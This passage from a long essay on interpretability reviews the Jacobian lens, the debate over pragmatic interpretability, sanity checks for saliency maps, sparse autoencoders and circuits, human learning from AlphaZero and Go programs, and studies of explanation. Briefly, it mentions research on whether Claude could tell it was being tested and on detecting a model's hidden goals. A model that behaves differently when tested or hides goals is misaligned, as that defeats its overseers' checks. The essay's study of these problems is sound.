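In July 2026, Anthropic published a different way of reading a model's activations, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find which concepts a model is ready to express.

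Gurnee and colleagues compare the resulting set of representations, which they call the J-space, to the global workspace. According to global workspace theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe the J-space as lying in a band of middle layers. They had discussed Gurnee and colleagues' study with one of its authors while it was in progress, and their questions influenced the final version. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result shows neither that Claude has experiences nor that it lacks them.

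The lens gives its results in words, so nobody has to label millions of features. But it finds only what the model is ready to output as words, and Gurnee and colleagues think that most of a model's processing is of another kind. Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 left out the rough estimate of the sum. If newer models are similar, the lens could show what a model is working on and still miss much of how it gets the answer.

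### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

Neel Nanda, first author of the study that found the clock method, now doubts that anyone will understand large models as thoroughly as the one in that study. Late in 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for those problems.

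One of his reasons is that simple methods sometimes work better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, worked better there than more complicated techniques. Another reason is time. Nanda told the podcast host Wiblin that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking before competition leads companies to deploy systems at or above human level. The dispute about the shuffle networks also supports him to some extent, since a task with a measurable result makes it harder to accept an explanation too early.

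Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers in May 2025, and reject the aim itself. If that aim is a complete account that a person can hold in mind, Lillicrap and Kording's argument about compression gives good reason to agree. But Lindsey and colleagues changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento by replacing one intermediate step, and Ameisen and colleagues explained why addition needs features for pairs. These mechanistic results about a large model are worth having even if nobody ever completes the account. Research on circuits has also continued, for example in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which cites the commentary.

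Defenders of the ambitious approach reply that researchers in basic science rarely know in advance what their work will be good for. A reader who commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. This is a fair objection to judging all research by its immediate use, but it does not answer Nanda's point about time, since Newton and Darwin had no deadline. The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects to the middle position and thinks researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measured result. He also warns that a system for putting a model's activations into words may invent the reasoning it is supposed to report.

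A better argument for ambition is that partial understanding can reveal a fault but cannot show that there is none. Pomerleau needed to explain only one corner of the picture to find out why his network swerved. But somebody who wants to be sure that a model has no hidden goal also has to know what the unexplained parts do. Lindsey and colleagues say that their own method might catch a dangerous mechanism by luck but could very easily miss one, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Nanda does not claim that pragmatic research would provide that assurance, and he argues that no single approach can guarantee it.

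## Tests of whether an explanation is true of the network

Interpretability methods can miss real mechanisms in a network and can also produce evidence of mechanisms that don't exist. An explanation may sound right only because it describes the texts or pictures given to the network, or because the method would produce a similar explanation for any network. As a control, researchers apply the method where they know there is nothing to find and check whether it still finds something.

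In 2009, neuroscientists ran a control in which they put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan in a way that was common at the time. The analysis picked out places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. This happened because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 10,000 places has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, about 500 of them will.

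*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Many of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was favourable. A simple classifier trained on the activations could also tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with some success. The usual correction would remove the chance correlations, but a random network still responds differently to "wonderful" and "dreadful", so a classifier can learn from its activations even though the network has learned nothing. Anyone who claims that training taught a network about sentiment therefore has to get better results from it than from a random network, which is harder than beating chance.

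### Heat maps that survive scrambled weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this kind of control to saliency maps, the heat maps on which Sullivan's argument partly relies. They took a network that labels photographs and replaced its weights with random ones, block by block, starting at the output. After 17 blocks, nothing the network had learned was left.

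The basic saliency map, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel (the gradient), changed as the weights were randomized. So did the maps from GradCAM. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many blocks were randomized, so they did not show what the network had learned.

Two other methods gave a confusing result on a photograph of a small bird. The bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks had become random. One of these methods multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. Suppose three pixels have the values 0, 0 and 0.9. With gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, the map is 0, 0 and 0.36. With random gradients of −0.3, 0.6 and −0.5, it is 0, 0 and −0.45. Both maps highlight the third pixel because it is the only part of the picture that isn't zero. The sign has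 changed, but a person looking at the colours can easily miss that.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the answer. Its maps resembled those of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a network or training.

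Later researchers adopted the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered some of the weaker methods so that their maps responded to the weights, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same response in every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the test to check a new kind of map. Passing is only weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them.

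### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The same doubt applies to sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's activations into candidate features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a stricter control, they fed a trained model new random numbers each time a word appeared, even if the word had appeared before.

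A language model read the texts that activated a feature, wrote a description, and then tried to predict from the description where else the feature would be active. Its predictions were scored for 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the stricter control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest model.

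In an untrained version of the largest model, one feature was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". Descriptions of such features can be accurate, because a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, but they describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models that the average score did not show. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the features covered a wider range of words from layer to layer, while in the random models they remained active on only one or a few words.

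Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and restricted the autoencoder instead. They gave it 73,728 random directions to use as features. In one version, the directions stayed fixed during training. In a milder one, each could turn by up to about 37°. If the usual scores measured how well an autoencoder had learned the model's features, these versions should have done much worse than an ordinary one. The milder version came close on all four scores:

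| What the score measures | Ordinary autoencoder | Milder restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of the features' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the last score, the researchers might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while it still holds that Parisians speak French.

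A turn of 37° leaves a lot of room for learning, so these numbers are less damning than they look. A direction that has turned that far can have 60% of its length along something new, whereas a random direction in this model, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, typically has only about 2% of its length along any given feature. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions fixed, the score for rebuilding the activations dropped to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training contributes something. In one comparison, however, fixed random directions matched the ordinary autoencoder at recognising concepts. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance, the same problem as in the dead salmon example.

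*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs that people had labelled to compare trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. One existing score barely differed between them, but another fell almost to zero for the untrained autoencoder and the random activations, which makes it a better test.

### How many explanations fit one small network

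Testing a method on a random network can reveal that it finds explanations even where nothing has been learned, but it cannot show that an explanation of a trained network is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether only one explanation fits, using networks small enough to try every circuit.

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could work this out as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and the researchers wanted to know which logical steps it used.

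They first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logical step. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. If any activation above 0.5 counts as "true", the unit computes "or". If only an activation above 1.5 counts, it computes "and". Both readings fit the unit, and each such choice multiplies the number of possible readings of the whole circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

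Researchers can also start with an algorithm and change units' activations to look for units that behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms this way and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading.

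These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different units as a separate explanation, and some of the circuits may differ by little more than a spare unit. "Exclusive or" also has just four cases, apart from some noise the researchers added, so it rules out few explanations. An explanation of the modular addition network has to fit thousands of cases. Consistent with this, the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, though only up to four. But real networks have many more parts in which to find an explanation. In a network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

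Passing these tests therefore shows that the network behaves as if it ran a certain algorithm, but not yet that this is *the* algorithm it runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two possible reasons why several explanations might pass. There may be too little evidence to choose between them, in which case a better experiment might decide. Or the network may contain several routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself, in which case a full explanation would describe every route. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seemed to get from Dallas to Austin both by way of Texas and directly.

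Méloux and colleagues discuss a less strict approach, which is to accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the network. That is reasonable for someone who will only use the network in situations like those already tested. It is less helpful when the explanations lead to different predictions, as the clock and pizza methods do about which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

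### Changing the supposed cause

Most claims about circuits rest on interventions. Researchers remove everything except the circuit to find out whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and remove only the circuit to find out whether it is necessary. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports both tests, and when its circuits were removed, the rest of the network performed almost as badly as a random choice. In a more specific test, researchers take the value of one supposed step from one run and insert it in another, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they changed the 20 in 20 + 15 to 36. If the explanation is right, the answer should change exactly as it predicts.

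Each test can mislead. Removing a real cause may have no effect because another part of the network takes over. Inserting a value can make something look like a cause when it isn't.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment about an ordinary language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The experiment adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connections to anything later in the model, so it cannot affect the output.

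Suppose this neuron's activation, g, is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. Another number, n, controls the verb and is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones. A researcher wrongly believes that the subject's gender determines the verb, searches for a quantity that behaves that way, and settles on g + n. This sum is −3 for "the man next to the counter" and 1 for "the woman next to the counter". To give the first sentence the value from the second, she must raise the sum by 4, and her method divides the increase equally between g and n. This moves n from −1 to 1, so the model writes "the man next to the counter are". Gender seems to control the verb, but the model never uses g. The difference in g between the two sentences only determined how much her method changed n.

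This idea is easy to reject because the model writes "the woman is" without the intervention. A false idea that also fitted the model's normal behaviour would be harder to catch. Sutter and colleagues call such combinations parasite features and found them in real language models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition.

The risk grows with the freedom a method has to combine activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if there is no limit on how complicated the combinations can be, nearly any network can be matched with any algorithm. In its experiments, even networks that could not do the task matched an algorithm for it almost perfectly. In such cases, the algorithm must come from the formula that translates activations into steps.

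Even simple scores can rate a circuit too high or too low. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same automated method, and shows that the standard faithfulness score is sometimes better for the circuit that does worse on new examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that a good circuit can get a bad score, because the score divides the circuit's effect by the whole network's effect. If those are 0.03 and 0.01, the circuit appears to be off by 200%, although the difference is only 0.02.

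### Tests with known answers

Researchers can judge a method more directly if they know beforehand what it should find. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations and gave each the correct number of features.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for about 67% of the variation, but recovered almost none of the directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth kind, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, TopK found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Heap and colleagues had achieved almost perfect recovery with an easier set of 512 directions in 256 dimensions. Nobody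 knows how many features a real language model has or how often each is active, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide to real models.

Researchers can also train a model to have a known quirk and test whether an interpretability method reveals it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how interpretable such a model is depends strongly on how it was trained. A method that succeeds on one artificial quirk may therefore fail on a quirk that arose differently.

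*MechRL* (2026) compares automatically discovered circuits with published circuits. This is a weaker test, because a published circuit may be wrong or incomplete, as both early accounts of the shuffle networks were. *MechRL* therefore also checks that removing the discovered circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size does not reproduce it.

### What has survived the controls

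Most of these critics still think that people should try to understand networks. Korznikov and colleagues say their results criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders and are "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that autoencoders find no more in trained models than in random ones. This position is fair, because flawed measures cannot show whether autoencoders work. For the same reason, good scores on those measures were never evidence of success.

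According to Méloux and colleagues, when the method that Sutter and colleagues tested was criticized earlier, its developers argued that its explanations were still useful because they let people predict and manipulate the model. The explanations are useful to someone who only wants to change the model's output, but not to someone who wants to know whether a hiring model relies on gender, because the method itself may have created the connection between gender and output.

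Some findings have done well against demanding controls. Heap and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues' chess research, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets with the same number of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. In their work on modular addition, Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies that their explanation left out, as a control.

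Correct predictions about unfamiliar cases are also good evidence for an explanation. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation of Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 came from simple sums, but it also held for the year in a journal citation. A combination of activations that worked on sums only by chance would probably have failed on the citation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a test of whether two models share an explanation before anyone has found it. The test could show how far an explanation of one model is likely to apply to another.

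### From the network to the world

An explanation that passed every test would still explain only the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists cannot conclude from an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it that the world works the same way. Accuracy is how well the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Even if both were perfect, they would not show that the model works like the thing it predicts.

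Someone could correctly describe every gear in a brass planetarium that predicts eclipses and understand exactly how it gets its dates, but gears don't cause real eclipses. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided scientists also use existing theory, evidence from similar systems or new experiments.

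## Experiments on whether people learn from what the machine learned

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game has become the standard example of a machine result that puzzled experts. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

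Anyone can now replay the game and see how the stone helped, but that doesn't show a player where to put a similar stone in the next game. If the move reflects an idea that people can learn, learning it should help them in positions they have never seen. Board games are convenient for testing this because players already train on puzzles and a strong program can grade their answers.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

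AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. People would have little hope of learning from it if its ideas had nothing in common with theirs. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) therefore looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, was a co-author.

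They used probes, which are simple formulas that try to work out a concept from a network's activations:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

The z's are the activations in one layer, and training adjusts only the w's and b and leaves the network unchanged. The concept might be whether the player to move still has both bishops, or how freely the pieces can move. The researchers wrote 116 concepts and took others from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written scoring rules. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on others.

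The probes recovered many of the concepts, at least in part. They generally did much worse on the raw board or an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to extract. Many concepts emerged after about 32,000 of the million training steps.

AlphaZero's evaluation also differed from Stockfish's in places. As AlphaZero got stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to recover from the network and then harder. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of a probe that predicted Stockfish's overall score from the network. In all 12 cases where the probe rated White much more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. The network had apparently begun to reflect the capture, while Stockfish's score had not.

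A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues say their results are far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero. Probes also find only concepts that somebody has already defined, so they would not solve Boge's Actually Smart Hans problem.

### A search for concepts that people lack

Several of the same researchers then looked for concepts without defining them first. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes the work. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

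They represented a concept as a vector v, a list with one number for each unit in a layer. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with one it rejected. If a concept motivated the choice, it should be more strongly present in the preferred continuation at every step t:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ| as small as possible, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

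Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those along the rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. If the player's plan was to prevent something, the inequality reverses.

Suppose a layer has three units, whose activations are 0.9, 0.4 and 2.0 in the preferred continuation and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.0 in the rejected one. A v of all zeros would satisfy the inequality without distinguishing the two continuations, so suppose the two sides must differ by at least 1. The first unit alone would need a weight of 10, because its activations differ by only 0.1. The third unit needs a weight of just 0.5, so the smallest solution is (0, 0, 0.5). As in a sparse autoencoder, keeping the total small makes most of the numbers zero. The problem is also convex, so a computer searching for the best solution cannot get stuck at one that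 is only better than its neighbours.

To improve the chance of finding interesting concepts, the researchers chose positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. The search still produced many vectors that were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters.

The first was teachability. For each concept, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector separated AlphaZero's preferred continuation from a rejected one. As a student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, and they trained it on some of them. If the concept was useful, the student should improve on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts that remained, the student learned in 50 passes through a small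 set of positions what would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of either kind:

novelty = error using k human directions − error using k AlphaZero directions

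They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

The novelty score measures how unusual a concept is in grandmasters' games, which is not quite the same as whether grandmasters know it. A player may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent or takes too long to calculate. The score also relies on AlphaZero's own network to describe the human games. It is a sensible way to choose candidate concepts, but only testing people could show whether the concepts were new to them.

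### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

The four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four of the concepts. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

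| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The last figure is 44% in the preprint, which would be 7 of 16. The fourth player's improvement is six percentage points in the journal's table, which also fits 16 puzzles better than 15.

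In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where Black could chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference in the resulting position was that Black's pawn had advanced one square, leaving Black's king less protected. AlphaZero could then give up its queen, worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth about six together. White stands better after this exchange if the pawn has advanced, but is lost otherwise. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

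Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactical threats to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for a long-term advantage. They also made a graph connecting their concepts with known ones, which linked this concept to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But they admit that their description may not capture the concept and that what its puzzles have in common may not be obvious. So they could select a concept and teach it by example without being able to say exactly what it was.

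All four players improved, but the experiment had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The second set may have been easier by chance, even though the researchers assigned the puzzles at random. The players may also have got used to the task, or learned that the answer was often a quiet, strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have prompted the players to look for such moves, but they think this is less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Still, a grandmaster who went from 0 to 5 correct answers may well have noticed what kind of move was usually correct.

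The researchers had a suitable control for the artificial student, which they also trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned much less from these than from the prototypes. However, the prototypes also helped it more when it was tested on random positions, so they may have taught it something about good chess in general as well as a particular concept. The same could be true of the grandmasters.

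The results by concept are modest. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. If improvement and decline were equally likely, 8 or more of the 10 changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary by luck, and this one seems too small. Players solve whole numbers of puzzles, so an average of 0.85 over 13 concepts means a total gain of 11. With 8 improvements, 3 ties and 2 declines, no set of gains with that total can have a standard error below about 0.32. At 0.32, the average gain would still be statistically significant by the usual test, but by a much smaller margin.

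Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct is also a problem, because a different move might be nearly as good, and a player might choose AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and as such it is encouraging. It shows that world-class players can agree more often with a stronger machine after studying a few of its choices, but it is much weaker evidence that they learned the 13 concepts.

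A stronger study would need more players, probably including some below world-championship level. Half could study prototypes of one concept, while the other half studied as many of AlphaZero's best moves from unrelated positions. Both groups would then solve puzzles on the taught concept and on an untaught one, with the two puzzle sets used in opposite orders. If players learn the specific concept, the first group should improve more than the second on that concept but not on the other. Another engine could score each move by how much it reduces the chances of winning, so that good alternatives earn credit. Some test positions should look like the prototypes but differ in a way that makes the idea fail. For example, a player who has understood the queen sacrifice should reject it when Black's pawn has not moved.

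### What Go players have gained in ten years

Professional Go offers a much larger but less controlled test. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one a superhuman program would have chosen. Human moves improved significantly after such programs appeared. Previously unseen moves also became more common and more closely associated with good play.

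This might mean that the programs encouraged players to explore ideas of their own, or that players copied computer suggestions nobody had yet tried in a professional game. Copying would also raise the measured quality of moves, because another program grades them. Averages of quality and novelty alone therefore cannot show whether players gained ideas or memorised moves.

In an earlier study, Shin and two colleagues argued that players learned little from watching AlphaGo's moves, and improved once they could use Leela Zero, an openly available program that also showed its evaluations of alternative moves and the likely continuations. This timing fits the idea that people learn more when they can check what would happen if they played differently, but it is not conclusive, because an open program also gave players far more positions to study and memorise.

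Memorisation has become important. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train daily by replicating the moves AI programs suggest, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. His July 2026 match against KataGo, the strongest Go program, shows how memory and judgement work together. He started each game with two extra stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points.

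Shin lost the first game. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* attributes part of his trouble to an unfamiliar move by KataGo. In the second game, he followed a sequence of more than 50 moves that players had adopted from AI programs, which required an excellent memory and settled a quarter of the board. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo began the sequence and Shin made no error in it. International Business Times instead reports that Shin steered the game into the sequence himself and chose a complicated version to limit KataGo's options.

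But nobody could have memorised the rest of the game. On move 102, he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two and started a fight, although he had planned to avoid fighting. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that after the match he observed that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind. A player can use a general expectation like this about the program's behaviour in positions he has never studied.

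Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, a human would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. His opinion is informed, but he had no games by a champion who had never trained with AI to compare with these. Broadcast estimates put Shin Jin-seo's chance of winning at 99% at the start, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

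Better play has not made the programs' choices transparent. Even top players don't understand all of AI's moves, according to an MIT Technology Review passage quoted in *Article* (towforce, 2026), a post on a computer chess forum. Lee Sedol told the magazine that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. A player who copies a move understands the program's output and may win because of it, but she has learned little about Go if she can't tell when the move would be wrong.

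### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Other experiments test people's understanding of the model instead of the game. They measure simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which participants used models to estimate apartment prices in New York. The models used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and only some participants could see the formula.

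Participants who saw the formula with two facts were best at predicting the model's estimates. But seeing how a model worked did not help people follow its estimates when doing so would have been beneficial. It also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them. So people who can predict a model's estimate may still fail to notice when it is wrong.

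Simple formulas are also a favourable case. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of post-hoc explanation for models that classified short texts or rows of data. They compared how people predicted a model's output before and after seeing the explanations, using separate examples for teaching and testing so that an explanation could not give away the answer. In another test, people predicted how the model would respond to an altered input.

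Only a few of the explanations clearly helped people predict the model's output. One well-known method, LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output, helped when the inputs were rows of data. Another, which compared the input with similar examples, helped people predict the output for altered inputs. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped them, so people may like an explanation that makes them no better at anticipating the model.

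### Feeling that one understands

People often overestimate how well they understand even ordinary objects. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, participants rated how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then tried to explain them step by step. After trying, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

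In 2024, Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, argued that AI could produce similar illusions among scientists. A researcher with an accurate model may believe she understands a phenomenon better than she does. She may also think she is considering every plausible hypothesis when she is considering only those that AI tools can test, or assume that the tools are neutral when their data and design reflect a point of view. Messeri and Crockett argue from earlier research, so their article does not show how common these illusions are in laboratories. But Hase and Bansal's result gives some reason to take the illusion of understanding seriously, because their participants could not reliably tell which explanations had improved their predictions.

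A better test is to have people use what they claim to understand. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) propose five levels of understanding an algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others evenly. The method replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller, and repeats until the remainder is zero. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3.

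1. Execution: find the answer for simple numbers such as 24 and 15.
2. Step-by-step evaluation: show every step for 462 and 948.
3. Representation: write instructions or code that work for any two numbers.
4. Exemplification or explanation: find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55, or explain the method intuitively to a student who struggles with remainders.
5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning: say how the steps would change if the numbers or the method changed.

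For the fifth level, they ask whether doubling the larger number always means more divisions. It doesn't, because 3 and 2 need two divisions, while 6 and 2 need only one. Somebody could pass the first three levels by following a memorised procedure, but would probably have trouble with this question.

Reid and Vempala tried the scale on 34 students, who answered questions about Euclid's method or a method for finding the greatest flow through a network of pipes. About 85% said they understood their algorithm. The researchers excluded those who said they did not, and those who answered fewer than half the questions, which left 23. This is a small sample for comparing five levels, and excluding the students who admitted confusion makes it less useful for measuring how accurately people judge their own understanding.

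The grandmasters' test mostly resembles the first level, since they had to find the right move in new examples. At the fourth level, a player would have to construct a position where the queen sacrifice works, and at the fifth, say what happens if Black's pawn stays where it was. The examiner knows the answers for Euclid's method because people wrote the algorithm, but may not have them for a learned solution. In chess, anyone can get them by moving the pawn back and running AlphaZero again. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, so they can find out why it rejected their plans.

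## Case studies of scientific findings drawn from trained models

A scientist can study a trained model much as a chess player can study AlphaZero, but she also has to check whether what she learns is true of the world. Researchers who have tried this have obtained a formula, a conjecture they later proved, a named mechanism inside the model, or only a prediction.

### A formula for gravity

Programs were finding formulas in data long before anyone looked for them inside neural networks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, an early program that searched for ratios and products of measured quantities that stay constant. Kepler's third law is one such pattern. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is and takes 1.881 years to orbit it, while Jupiter is 5.203 times as far and takes 11.86 years. Distance divided by time differs between the two planets,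 but the cube of the distance divided by the square of the time is about 1 for both.

Researchers now call such a search symbolic regression. A program builds formulas from a stock of symbols and favours those that are accurate and short. Suppose the force between two objects is 12, 3 and 1.33 at distances of 1, 2 and 3. The formula 12/r gives 12, 6 and 4, which is wrong, while 12/r² fits. The program ranks 12/r² above any longer formula that fits no better. The search is difficult because, with ten symbols to choose from, each extra symbol in the formula makes it ten times as long.

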